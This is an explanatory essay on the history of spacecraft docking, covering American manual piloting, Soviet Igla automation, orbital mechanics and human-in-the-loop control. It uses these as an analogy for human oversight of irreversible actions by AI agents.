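# Human pilots or automatic control: what the history of spacecraft docking says about keeping people in the loop for irreversible AI actions

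## What happens in a docking, and what does it mean for a person to be in control?

In a docking, one spacecraft, the chaser, flies slowly into another, the target, in orbit so that their mechanisms latch. Crews and cargo reach space stations this way. Neil Armstrong and David Scott made the first docking on 16 March 1966, steering an American Gemini capsule by hand into an uncrewed Agena rocket stage. The first automatic docking followed on 30 October 1967, between the Soviet craft Cosmos 186 and 188, according to the textbook *Automated Rendezvous and Docking of Spacecraft*. For some years afterward, Soviet automatic dockings failed more often than American manual ones.

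That contrast now turns up in arguments about artificial intelligence. AI agents are AI systems that carry out a task by taking a series of actions themselves, such as running commands or sending payments. Some of those actions are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo their effects, or that undoing them would be almost as bad as leaving the harm in place. Does the history of docking show that a person should stay in direct control of such actions? The answer depends largely on what steering a docking requires, and on how much the people who were "in control" did themselves.

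### From launch to latch

Before two craft can dock they have to rendezvous, which means coming close together in the same orbit at nearly the same speed. This takes far longer than the docking. The target is usually in orbit already, and the chaser goes into a lower orbit in the same plane. Lower orbits are faster, so the chaser catches up, which engineers call phasing. NASA's *Rendezvous and Proximity Operations Handbook* (1988), compiled for Space Shuttle crews and flight controllers, gives a rule of thumb that the chaser gains about ten times the difference in height on each trip round the Earth (the exact factor is 3π). A chaser 10 km below its target therefore gains about 94 km every hour and a half.

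Phasing needs only occasional engine firings, or burns, to raise or lower the orbit. It can last from a few hours to several days (Goodman and Brazzel, 2009, *Rendezvous Integration Complexities of NASA Human Flight Vehicles*). On Gemini, Apollo and the Shuttle, people on the ground calculated these early burns, because ground tracking gave the best positions and the onboard computers were small. Once the chaser's own radar or other sensors picked up the target, the calculations moved on board.

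Close-proximity operations begin when a spacecraft stops making separate burns and starts steering almost continuously relative to its target. For the Shuttle, Goodman and Brazzel put that point at about 2,000 feet, or 600 m. Usage varies a good deal. Polites (1998), in *An Assessment of the Technology of Automated Rendezvous and Capture in Space*, applies "proximity operations" to everything between 40 km and 100 m and calls the last 100 m the terminal phase.

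The approach of Crew Dragon, the capsule in which SpaceX flies astronauts to the International Space Station, is a recent example of the whole sequence. On its first visit, a burn brought the capsule inside the approach ellipsoid, an egg-shaped zone of 4 by 2 km around the station, and about 40 minutes later it passed a waypoint 400 m directly below the station (Davis, 2019). A Dragon then moves round until it faces the docking port. Its next waypoint is 220 m from the port and its last is 20 m away, according to the online guide *How to dock and undock with the ISS*.

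Then the two craft touch. The American, European, Russian, Japanese and Canadian space agencies share a docking standard, and NASA's *IDSS IDD Revision F* (2022) lists the conditions a docking mechanism should be able to handle at contact. Hinman and Bushman, of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, collected comparable figures for craft arriving at the Soviet station Mir.

| At first contact | Shared standard, 2022 | Arrivals at Mir |
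|---|---|---|
| Closing speed | 0.05 to 0.10 m/s | 0.1 to 0.3 m/s |
| Sideways speed | up to 0.04 m/s | under 0.1 m/s |
| Sideways offset | up to 0.10 m | 0.15 to 0.3 m |
| Tilt | up to 4° | no figure |
| Rotation | up to 0.20° per second | under 0.7° per second in roll, under 0.6° in pitch and yaw together |

The closing speeds in the shared standard are less than a tenth of walking pace. They have a minimum as well as a maximum because the latches need some push to engage. Designers may supply that push with thrust after contact, and craft arriving at Mir fired their engines on contact to press themselves against the station.

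Under the shared standard, guide petals on the chaser's docking ring touch first. The ring shifts to absorb the offset and tilt until it lies flat against the target's ring and the latches close, which completes soft capture. The mechanism then damps out the remaining motion and draws the two craft together, and twelve hooks clamp the joint tight enough to hold air, which completes hard capture. On Crew Dragon's first docking, the step from soft to hard capture took about ten minutes, according to SpaceNews' *Crew Dragon ISS docking*.

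### Why steering in orbit defies intuition

In June 1965, the astronaut James McDivitt tried to reach Gemini 4's spent booster the way a driver catches up with the car in front, by pointing the capsule at it and speeding up. The booster drew away, and McDivitt gave up after using nearly half the propellant.

The mathematics shows what went wrong. Petersen, Caverly and colleagues (2023), in *Safe and Constrained Rendezvous, Proximity Operations, and Docking*, set out the standard equations for a chaser near a target in a circular orbit. Let x be the chaser's height above the target's orbit, y its distance forward along that orbit, and n the orbit's angular speed, which is 2π divided by the period T. With the thrusters off, and leaving out air drag and motion out of the orbital plane,

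ẍ = 3n²x + 2nẏ

ÿ = −2nẋ

Now take a chaser sitting at rest some way behind the target in the same orbit, and give it a forward push Δv. Measured from where it started, it moves as follows:

x(t) = (2Δv/n)(1 − cos nt)

y(t) = (Δv/n)(4 sin nt − 3nt)

Put in a push of 0.1 m/s and a period of 5,500 seconds, typical of a low orbit. For about ten minutes the push seems to work, and the chaser gains some 40 m on the target. But it has also climbed by about as much, and it is slowing. After 19 minutes it is level with its starting point again and well over 100 m too high. After one full orbit the sine term is zero and the other term leaves

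y(T) = −3TΔv = −3 × 5,500 × 0.1 = −1,650 m.

After one orbit, a push of 0.1 m/s towards the target leaves the chaser about 1.6 km further behind. In a straight line, the same push would have carried it 550 m forward. The handbook gives a similar example, in which a push of 1 foot per second towards the target leaves the chaser about 17,000 feet further away per orbit. That scales to about 1.7 km for 0.1 m/s.

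The factor of three comes from how an orbit's period depends on its size. Extra speed raises the far side of the orbit, and the longer path takes more time, so a small percentage gain in speed lengthens the period by about three times that percentage. At an orbital speed of roughly 7.6 km/s, a gain of 0.1 m/s is one part in 76,000. The chaser then completes its lap about a fifth of a second late, which leaves it more than a kilometre and a half behind where it would have been. To catch a target ahead, the chaser has to slow down, drop into a lower and quicker orbit, and climb back at the right moment.

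These effects still apply near the target, but they have less time to act. Over short times the unwanted climb is close to n·Δv·t², so it grows with the square of the time since the push. At 0.1 m/s, a chaser covers the last 3 m in 30 seconds and drifts off its line by about 0.1 m. Over the last 30 m, with no correction, it would drift by about 10 m. The common description of the end of a docking as straight-line flight therefore holds only for the last few metres, and even there the drift can use up the whole sideways allowance in the shared standard. Further out, a pilot or computer has to keep correcting the path.

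The nudges are easy for a person, though. The target slides slowly off the centre of the sight and the pilot fires the thrusters to bring it back. Nobody can fly the phasing by eye, and American crews relied on calculation for it from the start.

### How much time there is, and what nobody can take back

At 0.1 m/s the last 30 m take 300 seconds. At 0.3 m/s, the top of the range for Mir, they take 100.

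Stopping takes little of that time. According to the handbook, firing two of the Shuttle's jets for five seconds changes its speed by 1 foot per second. At that rate a pilot could cancel 0.3 m/s in about five seconds and three quarters of a metre, and 0.1 m/s in under two seconds and less than 10 cm. If the pilot needs another five seconds to notice a fault, decide and move a hand, the last chance to stop comes a little over 2 m from contact at the higher speed and about 0.6 m at the lower. That leaves roughly a minute and a half at the higher speed, or nearly five minutes at the lower, to watch and judge the approach. The margin is wide, though these are estimates for one vehicle and assume a pilot who is already paying attention.

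Crews can also make more time by stopping on purpose. Holding position directly ahead of or behind the target takes hardly any thrust, because both craft are in the same orbit. A chaser below the target has to keep using thrust to stay there, because its orbit is faster. Shuttle crews stopped about 9 m from Mir, checked their alignment and waited while flight controllers in Houston and Moscow decided whether to proceed, as Polites describes. On its first visit to the International Space Station in 2019, Crew Dragon came to 150 m and then backed away to 180 m before the final approach, according to NASA's *SpaceX Crew Dragon Successfully Docks to Station*. The retreat was a rehearsal for an abort, which means breaking off an action and moving to a safe state.

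Until the last metre or two, a crew or a computer can reverse nearly everything except the fuel and time already used. According to Hinman and Bushman, when the automatic system broke off an approach to Mir, the craft went back out to about 100 km and tried again about two days later. Aborting close to the target is also risky, because a chaser that brakes hard fires its thrusters towards the target, and the exhaust can push or damage it.

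A completed docking can also be undone. The hooks can open, and the shared docking standard requires a system that pushes the two craft apart. In 1966, the crew of Gemini 8 undocked in a hurry when the joined craft began to tumble.

The irreversible part of a docking is a collision. If the chaser arrives too fast, or far enough off the axis to miss the mechanism, it can break the docking gear or puncture a pressurised hull, and no later command can repair the damage. The decisions that determine whether a collision happens are made in the seconds just before contact. Mistakes during launch, phasing and most of the approach are easier to correct.

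### Ways of sharing control

Most dockings fall somewhere between fully manual and fully automatic. Manual control means that a person steers with hand controllers, usually with help from radar and a computer. On Gemini, a radar measured range and bearing to the target, and a computer calculated the change in velocity the capsule needed. The crew read the result off a display, turned the capsule and fired the thrusters. Somewhere between 60 and 15 m from the target, the radar became too inaccurate to use, and the pilots then relied largely on what they saw through the window. Shuttle crews had better instruments but also used simple tools. Goodman and Brazzel mention clear plastic rulers laid over the television screens to read off distance, and a timer for working out closing speed by hand.

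The Shuttle also used two kinds of human control within a single rendezvous. Crews flew the small-thruster burns themselves with a hand controller. For burns of the larger orbital engines, a crew member gave approval by pressing an "execute" key shortly before ignition, and the computer did the rest. Both count as having a human in the loop, because the action does not go ahead unless a person performs or approves it.

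With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it or take over. On crewed Soviet and later Russian ships, an automatic system usually steered by a fixed programme while the crew monitored it and served as the backup. Similarly, NASA's Orion capsule can rendezvous and dock autonomously, and its crew can take manual control of its attitude and flight path, according to *Orion Handling Qualities During ISS Proximity Operations and Docking*. A takeover occurs when a person assumes control from an automatic system in the middle of the task.

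One flight can move between these arrangements. According to Orbital Velocity's *Crew Dragon 'Endeavour' docks with space station*, the first astronauts to ride Crew Dragon, in 2020, held the capsule about 200 m from the station, flew it by hand to prove that they could, and gave control back to the computer. A final go or no-go poll followed at 20 m. So the crew were on the loop for most of the approach, steered for a few minutes, and then the flight needed human approval to continue.

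You can tell the two kinds of oversight apart by what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop the action should not happen, and with a human on the loop it goes ahead. But a chaser already coasting towards a port at 0.1 m/s will arrive whether or not anybody approves. Requiring approval is therefore only meaningful if the craft is standing still when approval is requested, which is the purpose of the holds at 9 m and 20 m. Between the last hold and contact, a person who wants to prevent the docking has to act. Research on monitoring has closely studied whether people who have been watching a machine act in time.

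The person in control need not be aboard the chaser. Russian cargo ships carry no crew, but someone on the station can steer an approaching one by hand using a remote-control system called TORU. A veto is a weaker form of remote control. According to Spaceflight Now's *Dragon rendezvous profile*, the flight plan for the SpaceX cargo Dragon's first trip to the station, in 2012, called for astronauts on the station to test commands telling it to hold or abort, starting when it was 250 m below them. People on Earth can also be in control. Polites notes that Russian ground controllers had the displays and controls to fly an approach manually, and Hinman and Bushman understood from Soviet engineers that the process could be run either from the ground or by the docking craft's own computer.

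Full automation is at the far end, as in the 1967 docking, when neither craft had anyone aboard and the radio system Igla guided one to the other. People still shape this kind of approach, but they do so earlier. During automatic approaches to Mir, the onboard computer checked about 100 quantities once a second and broke off the approach if any of them left its permitted range. Engineers at the control centre set those ranges, and in a few cases widened one.

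Crew Dragon's final approach has one more handover, from the crew to the computer. A few metres from the port, the capsule reaches its "crew hands-off point", after which the crew leave any abort to the capsule. *How to dock and undock with the ISS* puts this point at under 5 m from the port and about 25 seconds before docking; other accounts say 2 m. The figures are compatible, since a craft moving at 0.1 m/s covers 2.5 m in 25 seconds. Although the astronauts aboard can fly the capsule, the computer has sole charge during the seconds when a mistake would be hardest to undo.

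## How did American crews dock by hand, and how often did it work?

Only the computer controls Crew Dragon in the last few seconds before contact. From Gemini 8 in 1966 to the last Shuttle flight in 2011, NASA had a pilot do this. Crews on 63 American missions reached a target they meant to dock with, and 62 of them docked, though a few needed several tries. Gemini 9 could not dock because its target still had its launch cover on.

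### Why NASA left docking to pilots

NASA could probably have automated docking much earlier if it had wanted to. Adam Brody, who studied piloted docking at NASA's Ames Research Center, pointed out in *Manned versus Unmanned Rendezvous and Capture* (1991) that the Soviet Union had done it in 1967 and that American technology was surely at least as good 24 years later. The first reason he gave for NASA's reliance on manual docking was that its commanders came from the military and wanted to fly the spacecraft themselves. The Shuttle could land automatically, but up to 1991 no crew had let it do so. Brody quotes the astronauts Michael Collins, who saw putting pilots in control as the whole point of crewed spaceflight, and Buzz Aldrin, who had seen too many autopilots malfunction.

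Experience on Mercury, NASA's first crewed capsule, supported the same conclusion. Mercury flew largely automatically, but its pilot could fire the braking rockets by hand. Air & Space's *The Astronaut Question* reports that this was fortunate because the automatic system for firing them gave trouble. After only three crewed flights, the technical director of an Air Force behavioural laboratory concluded that astronauts had saved missions by compensating for broken equipment. Three flights are little evidence for a general rule, but the next capsule, Gemini, gave its crew much more control. A National Academies paper describes it as almost entirely manual, without even an automatic abort, so the crew had to read the instruments and decide for themselves.

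On several Mercury flights, NASA had astronauts watch released objects and flashing lights to test whether they could see well enough to pilot by hand, according to John Goodman's *Rendezvous and Proximity Operations of the Space Shuttle*.

Money mattered at least as much as piloting tradition. Goodman, a rendezvous specialist on the Shuttle programme, later devoted a chapter of *History of Space Shuttle Rendezvous* to why NASA never fully automated the task, and he and Brazzel gave part of the answer in a 2009 paper. On Gemini, Apollo and the Shuttle, managers preferred new crew procedures to new hardware or software because they saved time and money. Launch and re-entry were more dangerous than rendezvous and had priority for money, weight and computer capacity. The success of Gemini and Apollo crews lowered the priority of rendezvous further, because it was partly why engineers designing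 the Shuttle assumed that rendezvous carried little technical risk.

As a result, designers kept cutting equipment that an automatic system would have needed. Designers of Freedom, the space station NASA was planning in 1991, removed its docking laser early on. Brody wrote that without that laser or something like it, no spacecraft would dock there automatically.

Brody also argued that people are good controllers but poor monitors, so a pilot who steers will do better than one who watches. The evidence for this came from aviation, nuclear plants and subways, not from docking. Brody then quoted two psychologists, Kantowitz and Casper, who held that society wants a human to have ultimate responsibility for complex systems, even where adding one usually makes the system perform worse. Of all the reasons for manual docking, only the ones about monitoring and coping with faults imply that a crew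 will do the job better than a machine. Responsibility, the pilots' preferences and the budget were reasons for manual control whether or not crews did better.

### What the pilot did and what the machine did

Gemini's target, the Agena, made docking much easier. It carried a transponder that strengthened the radar echo, two bright flashing lights, and a spring-mounted cone to guide the capsule's nose and absorb the impact. According to Polites, the capsule's computer could use the radar's readings at distances from 450 km down to 150 m. The crew had one hand controller to turn the capsule and another to move it in any direction.

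The planners also designed the approach to suit the pilot. *Summary of Rendezvous Operations*, by Evans and Czarnik, describes the standard method of the early flights. Ground controllers calculated burns that put the capsule in an orbit 15 nautical miles (28 km) below the Agena, where it steadily caught up. The crew waited until the Agena was 27° above the horizontal, then made a burn straight towards it, which put them on a path to meet it about a third of an orbit later. They made two small corrections at 12-minute intervals and braked by hand, using the radar and their eyes.

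NASA's standard procedure was to fire straight at the target, which had failed on Gemini 4. It worked here because of where the capsule started. With Gemini's numbers, the equations of motion in the previous section give a burn of about 9.7 m/s, pointed some 25° above the horizontal, to meet the target after 130° of orbit. That is almost exactly the direction of the target. (Evans and Czarnik list 32 feet, or 9.8 m, per second for a typical flight.) The planners deliberately chose the one moment when the instinctive move was nearly right, so that if the guidance system failed, the pilot could still aim by looking out of the window.

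Planners also had to compromise on how far below the target the crew should fly. A smaller height difference made the target easier to see, but it also meant that small errors earlier in the flight changed the time of the burn by more. The planners expected that time to vary by up to 8 minutes either way at 15 nautical miles below the target, and by up to 15 minutes at 7 nautical miles. The flights were more accurate than they had feared, and later crews approached from 5 to 7 nautical miles below.

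On Gemini 8, the first flight to dock, Armstrong and Scott made nine manoeuvres in six hours. They stopped 150 feet (46 m) from the Agena, with no relative motion, and docked 35 minutes later, according to the chronology in NASA's *Flight Tests*.

Apollo worked in much the same way. After a Moon landing, the lunar module chased the command ship using a radar that worked from 740 km down to 24 m. Apollo crews also had an optical sight, a lit pattern that the pilot looked through to line up the ships. They could also use it to estimate distance roughly, because an object of known size looks bigger as it gets closer. A target 4 m across fills 2° of the view at about 115 m and 4° at about 57 m. This method worked only if the light was good and the target faced the expected way, and Goodman and Brazzel add that it was not precise enough for the docking itself.

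Gemini and Apollo pilots looked straight along the docking axis and made contact at about 1 foot (0.3 m) per second. Shuttle pilots needed cameras to see the alignment and had to make contact at about a tenth of that speed. Many of the Shuttle's targets had no transponder, so its radar picked them up only at 10 to 15 nautical miles, according to NASA's rendezvous handbook. A laser in the payload bay measured range and speed from 1.5 km down to 1.5 m, and the crew also had a hand-held laser. Within about 90 m, the pilot steered using a camera in the centre of the docking mechanism.

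### The American tally

The table counts missions first, because the number of dockings depends on how one counts practice runs. It includes every mission in which the crew reached a target they intended to dock with.

| Programme | Missions reaching a docking target | Missions that docked | Separate dockings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, 1966 | 5 | 4 | 4, plus practice |
| Apollo, 1969–1972 | 9 | 9 | 17 |
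| Skylab, 1973 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Apollo-Soyuz, 1975 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Shuttle to Mir, 1995–1998 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Shuttle to International Space Station, 1999–2011 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Total | 63 | 62 | 73, plus practice |

The Gemini figures and the two dockings between Apollo and the Soviet Soyuz come from NASA's *Pathfinder Autonomous Rendezvous and Docking Project* (1990), and the nine Mir missions are those covered in *Linking the Space Shuttle and Space Stations*. The other figures come from adding up individual flights. A lunar mission needed two dockings, one to pull the lunar module out of its rocket stage and another after the landing. Eight Apollo missions made both, and Apollo 13 made only the first. The first Skylab crew docked twice. On Apollo-Soyuz, the American crew had to collect a connecting module from their rocket before docking with Soyuz.

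The table omits Gemini 4, because McDivitt never meant to dock, and Gemini 6, because its Agena target blew up before the crew launched. It also omits everything the Shuttle caught with its robot arm, including satellites and the first piece of the International Space Station.

How good the record looks depends on what counts as a failure. Dougherty and Meyer (1991), in *The Real-time Operations of the Space Shuttle Orbiter during Rendezvous*, credited the Shuttle with a 100% success rate in rendezvous. Yet in February 1984 the crew of STS-41B had to give up a planned rendezvous when their target, a balloon 6 m wide, inflated inside its casing and burst. Goodman (2007), in *Lessons Learned From Seven Space Shuttle Missions*, traces that to a badly crimped lanyard. The flying was not at fault there or on Gemini 9, but I would include both cases in a comparison that counts every broken part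 against an automatic system. The table also favors the crews by giving a mission full credit however many times they had to try, and one Apollo crew tried six times.

### What went wrong, and what was to blame

Gemini 4's failed attempt to reach its own booster is the one clear case of bad piloting, though nobody had taught the pilot, McDivitt, the right method. He also had no radar to measure the distance, because NASA first tested the rendezvous radar in orbit on Gemini 5. Evans and Czarnik count the attempt among the early failures that showed where the programme needed more analysis, simulation and training.

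Twenty-seven minutes after Gemini 8 docked, an electrical short made one of the capsule's thrusters fire, and the joined craft began to roll. Armstrong and Scott first suspected the Agena, so they undocked from it. The capsule then spun faster, because the faulty thruster was their own and now had much less mass to turn. It was soon rotating at nearly one revolution a second, according to the history site American Spacecraft. Armstrong shut down the main thrusters and stopped the spin with a separate set meant for re-entry. The crew had to come home early because they had used that set.

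The fault was in a thruster circuit, and a person first misread it, then recovered from it. In response, engineers added a master switch from Gemini 9 on, which let the crew cut power to all the thrusters at once and then check the circuit breakers one at a time to find the short.

Gemini 9 could not dock because of a fault in its target. A rocket failure on 17 May 1966 had destroyed the intended Agena, so NASA launched a simpler substitute. When Thomas Stafford and Eugene Cernan reached it in June, its protective cover was hanging half open over the docking cone, because workers on the ground had not connected the release lanyards properly. Stafford said it looked like an angry alligator. Piloting skill could not fix this, so the crew kept clear.

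They used the time to practise rendezvous instead, and the results show what a pilot can and cannot do by eye. For one exercise, Stafford moved away from the target and came back without radar. According to *An Angry Alligator*, a chapter of NASA's history of the programme, the crew plotted their position with a sextant, checked it against a chart prepared before the flight, and returned with four manoeuvres. For another, they approached from above and could hardly see the target against the Earth. Evans and Czarnik concluded that a crew approaching that way would have very little chance of success if the radar failed.

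In July, a computer problem nearly made Gemini 10 miss its Agena. John Young took over by hand and docked. Astronomy's *How Project Gemini changed spaceflight* quotes the astronauts' chief, Deke Slayton, as saying the crew had to "eyeball their way in".

The radar did fail on Gemini 12, in November 1966. It picked up the Agena at long range and then stopped giving usable readings. Fortunately, the crew included Buzz Aldrin, who had written a doctoral thesis on orbital rendezvous and had done much to develop the backup methods, which amounted to doing the computer's work on paper. In one version, described in NASA's *Gemini Summary Conference*, the crew kept the nose on the target and noted its angle, distance and closing speed every minute. When the angle passed 21.4°, they started entering the readings on a chart, which gave the size and time of the next burn. They compared this answer with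 those from the computer and the ground.

The radar had failed, so Aldrin had no distances and worked from angles he measured with a sextant. He and James Lovell docked 4 hours and 14 minutes after launch, on the third orbit, as planned. A Shuttle crew also had to work without radar in April 2010, when the antenna that served as the radar failed on STS-131. They used star trackers and lasers to reach the space station.

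Apollo 14 had a different problem. On Apollo, a probe on the command ship slid into a hollow cone, the drogue, on the lunar module. Small latches in the tip of the probe caught first, and the probe then pulled the ships together until twelve larger latches closed around the tunnel. On 31 January 1971, on the way to the Moon, Stuart Roosa flew the probe into the drogue, but the small latches did not catch. He backed off and tried again, but they still did not catch, and the crew could not land without the lunar module.

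Roosa made five failed attempts over more than an hour and a half. The sixth succeeded after engineers in Houston suggested bypassing the small latches. Roosa held the ships together with the thrusters while the crew retracted the probe, so that the twelve large latches could close directly. The crew later examined the probe and found nothing obviously wrong, and engineers suspected a bit of debris or ice. The docking in lunar orbit, with the same probe, went normally.

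The first Skylab crew ran into much the same fault in May 1973. Pete Conrad docked with the damaged station without trouble, then undocked so that Paul Weitz could stand in the open hatch and pull at a jammed solar panel with a pole. That failed, partly because, according to Goodman, the exhaust disturbed Skylab when Conrad braked, Skylab fired its own jets to steady itself, and the two craft drifted apart. When Conrad tried to dock again, the small latches would not catch.

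The crew worked through the backup procedures. In the end they put on their spacesuits, let the air out of the capsule, opened the forward hatch and bypassed some of the wiring in the probe. Conrad then pushed the capsule against the station until the large latches closed.

Both of these were faults in the docking mechanism, and steering wasn't the difficult part in either case. A new idea from the ground and a crew able to try it saved the Apollo 14 docking, and people with tools next to the broken part saved the one at Skylab. Having a crew present would have helped just as much if a computer had flown the approach.

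People also sometimes introduced errors. In January 1990, as the Shuttle crew of STS-32 closed in on a science satellite, the radar locked on earlier than expected. The written procedures did not cover this, but the data looked good and Mission Control asked the crew to use it. At such long range the radar had a hidden error. As a result, the next burn was too large by about 4 feet (1.2 m) per second, and the Shuttle missed its planned position by 4.9 nautical miles (9 km) and came in too fast. The crew braked harder by hand and still arrived within a minute of the planned time. Goodman's analysis found that the star tracker alone would have been accurate enough. This case is not in the table because the satellite was retrieved by robot arm, but it illustrates both how people could let a bad sensor reading into a manual rendezvous and how a crew could correct for it.

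### What it cost

Manual docking took a lot of work on the ground. Evans and Czarnik credited much of Gemini's success to extensive analysis, simulation and training, and Dougherty and Meyer wrote that the Shuttle's record took considerable planning and training. Since NASA had chosen procedures over hardware, it needed a procedure for everything that might break. For Apollo, planners wrote complex rescue plans in which either ship could chase the other, and refined them throughout the programme, though no crew ever had to fly one.

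Polites, comparing the American and Soviet programmes in 1998, wrote that American rendezvous was labour-intensive and expensive because NASA tailored it to each flight and did not try to standardise it. The Soviet Union had both automated and standardised its operations, so it is hard to say how much of the American expense came from using pilots and how much from planning every flight differently.

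Removing hardware sometimes left the pilot with more than he could do. In 1964 NASA removed the rendezvous radar from Apollo's command ship to save weight. If the lunar module broke down in lunar orbit, the one astronaut left aboard the command ship was supposed to rescue it using only a sextant to navigate. By the summer of 1967, studies had shown that he would not have enough time to take the sightings he needed, or enough propellant. That September NASA ordered engineers to adapt the ship's radio to measure distance, and the new equipment first went to the Moon on Apollo 10.

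The Shuttle had this problem for thirty years. Its thrusters each produced 870 pounds (3,900 newtons) of thrust, far more than those of earlier craft, and their exhaust could set a small satellite tumbling. In 1973 NASA checked the design with 491 simulated dockings flown by people, but left out the exhaust. Senior managers did not grasp the problem until 1977, when it was too late to change the thrusters. So pilots learned new ways to approach, and engineers changed the control software to brake with jets that pointed less directly at the target. According to Goodman and Brazzel, this avoided expensive changes to the vehicle, but NASA had to develop and check custom approaches for most rendezvous flights, which raised the Shuttle's operating costs for as long as it flew.

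The most obvious drawback was that American spacecraft could not dock without a crew nearby. Every docking put people at risk, as Gemini 8 had shown at the first attempt. Needing a crew also ruled out jobs that were too dull or too far away for astronauts. Skylab's last crew left in February 1974, and the station fell back to Earth in July 1979, before the Shuttle that might have raised its orbit was ready. By then uncrewed Soviet ships were refuelling a Soviet station. In 1990 NASA was planning a remote-controlled space tug, but remote control only works within reach of a good radio link. A robot bringing rock samples back from Mars would have to dock by itself, because radio signals take minutes to get there. In 1998, Polites found that NASA still had no automatic docking system and no serious programme to develop one.

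## How did early Soviet automatic docking work, and why did it fail?

By 1998, uncrewed Russian cargo ships had been docking with space stations for twenty years. But Igla, the radio system that guided the first automatic docking, had a poor record on crewed flights in its first decade. Between 1968 and 1977, Soviet crews got close enough to attempt a docking 13 times, and six of those crews came home without docking. On two of those six flights, however, Igla was working normally when a cosmonaut took over and failed to dock.

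### Why the designers automated

The preference for automation goes back to Vostok, the capsule in which Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space in 1961. In *Human-Machine Issues in the Soviet Space Program*, Gerovitch finds the usual explanations too simple. Designers often said that Soviet rockets could lift enough weight for duplicate automatic equipment, since Vostok weighed about 4.5 tons and the American Mercury at most 1.8. But they could have used that weight for better manual controls, and they admitted that they needed the duplicates because the equipment was so unreliable. Cosmonauts blamed rocket engineers who had never designed for a pilot, but Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, had started out building gliders, and two of his deputies had designed aircraft.

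A more convincing explanation is how Vostok won approval. The military wanted a spy satellite, and Konstantin Feoktistov, one of Korolev's designers, promised officials a crewed capsule that could also fly as a spy satellite. Since a spy satellite needs no crew, the engineers designed the automatic controls first and added manual ones later. They even blocked Gagarin's manual controls with a combination lock, in case he lost his mind in orbit. They put the combination in a sealed envelope on board, but two people told him the number before launch.

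Soyuz, which introduced docking to the Soviet space program, also had to fly without a crew. Ponomareva (1998), in *The Human Factor in Space Exploration*, explains that the designers first meant it to be part of a Moon ship assembled in orbit. That plan needed five dockings, four of them between uncrewed craft, so Soyuz needed an automatic system before anyone had asked whether pilots would do the job better.

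The designers had other reasons to keep it once that plan was gone. They could test an automatic craft without risking a crew, and cosmonauts would need less training. They also distrusted people. According to Gerovitch, Feoktistov told the cosmonauts that the automatic systems would do essentially all the work "in order to avoid any accidental human errors".

The cosmonauts had little power to object. The Soviet Union had no equivalent of NASA, and Korolev's design bureau decided much more than engineering, including which missions to fly and who should fly them. The Air Force trained the cosmonauts but had little say in the design of their spacecraft. When the cosmonauts complained that aircraft designers regularly consulted test pilots, Vasily Mishin, who took over the bureau after Korolev's death in 1966, wanted to train his own engineers as cosmonauts instead.

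### The cosmonauts' objections

Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of cosmonaut training, wrote in his diary in December 1968 that the designers had "over-automated" their spacecraft. He thought the attempt to make Soyuz fully automatic had put the Soviet Union two or three years behind the United States.

The cosmonauts argued that a person could handle surprises, work round broken equipment and make repairs. They already had a good example from March 1965, when the automatic system that turned the Voskhod 2 capsule for its return to Earth failed and Pavel Belyayev had to do the job by hand. The designers had moved the sight and the hand controller to one side to make room for other equipment, and he could not use them from his seat. He lay across both seats while Alexei Leonov held him in place. They landed off course in a forest, but both survived.

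Ponomareva, who trained as a cosmonaut but never flew, made a subtler objection. No automatic system is perfectly reliable, so someone will eventually have to take over. But a cosmonaut who only watches will lose the skill to do it, and practice on the ground does not fully replace steering in flight, so improving the automatic system weakens its human backup. She also pointed out that designers who worried about human error tended to forget that people on the ground could make mistakes too.

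Two pairs of uncrewed craft had docked by April 1968, so she is wrong to write that none of Igla's first test dockings succeeded. Her argument does not depend on Igla's early record.

Training made the problem worse. The designers wanted cosmonauts to carry out a programme exactly, and the training manual gave repetition as the main method. Yet the designers also expected the crew to improvise when something broke. Gerovitch calls this the paradox of disciplined initiative.

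Even then, cosmonauts had to ask the ground before any critical action, including taking the controls. According to their training manual, Mission Control made the most important decisions. Soviet designers had given every critical system three independent lines of control: automatic, remote control from the ground, and manual control by the crew. In principle, this design allowed more human involvement than a crew alone would provide. But asking the ground required radio contact, and one pass over the tracking station at Ussuriysk, in the far east of the country, lasted about ten minutes.

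### How Igla brought two spacecraft together

In 1962, Korolev's bureau asked a Moscow radio institute, now called RIPI, to look into automatic docking. According to RIPI, the requirements for accuracy and weight seemed impossible. A team under Yevgeny Kandaurov achieved a docking in orbit about five years after the request. The equipment covered the spacecraft in aerials, and according to Scientific Russia, Korolev complained that his engineers had built him an "antenna carrier".

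Igla consisted of an interrogator on the chaser, which sent out radio signals, and a transponder on the target, which answered them. The approach went roughly as follows.

Controllers on the ground timed the second launch so that the two craft would start out close together. For Soyuz 3 in 1968, the craft had to be within 20 km of each other, and controllers allowed a launch delay of no more than one second because a target in low orbit moves nearly 8 km in that time. The chaser then searched for the target with a set of wide-angle antennas.

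During lock-on, a second set of antennas, held steady by gyroscopes, took over and tracked the target. The target turned to face the chaser and had to keep facing it until contact.

Igla measured the distance to the target, the closing speed, and how fast the line of sight to the target was turning. Hinman and Bushman explain that it determined direction by comparing signal strength at different antennas.

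**Steering.** The chaser tried to keep the target at a constant bearing. If the distance to the target is ρ and the line of sight is turning at a rate ω, the chaser's sideways speed relative to that line is

v = ρω

If the line of sight is not turning (ω is zero) and the distance is shrinking, the two craft will meet. Sailors use the same rule to predict collisions. At a distance of 1 km, a line of sight turning at 0.1° per second means a sideways speed of about 1.7 m/s. The chaser fired its engine to cancel that speed, and fired it again to slow its approach to the speed set for each distance. An early Soyuz might need about 20 firings in one approach.

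For the last stretch before contact, the chaser used small thrusters and a third set of antennas. The two craft had to line up to within about one degree so that a probe and cone much like Apollo's could engage.

All this happened without a digital computer. Soyuz flew with analogue circuits until the end of the 1970s.

The design had two weaknesses that mattered later. It needed a cooperative target, with power, a working transponder and the ability to turn, and its steering depended entirely on Igla's measurements. If Igla measured the distance wrong, the chaser would fly at the wrong speed, and the crew had no second instrument to check the measurement against.

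### The first automatic docking

The Soviet Union launched Kosmos 186 on 27 October 1967 and its target, Kosmos 188, three days later. Both were uncrewed versions of Soyuz. Vladimir Komarov, the pilot of the first crewed Soyuz, had died that April when its parachute failed.

The craft docked 62 minutes after the second launch, according to NASA's *50 Years Ago*. RIPI reports that the approach took 54 minutes from a distance of 24 km, so it must have begun almost as soon as Kosmos 188 reached orbit. Controllers on the ground took no part in the approach and had to wait while the craft passed over the Pacific, the Atlantic and Africa, out of reach of Soviet stations.

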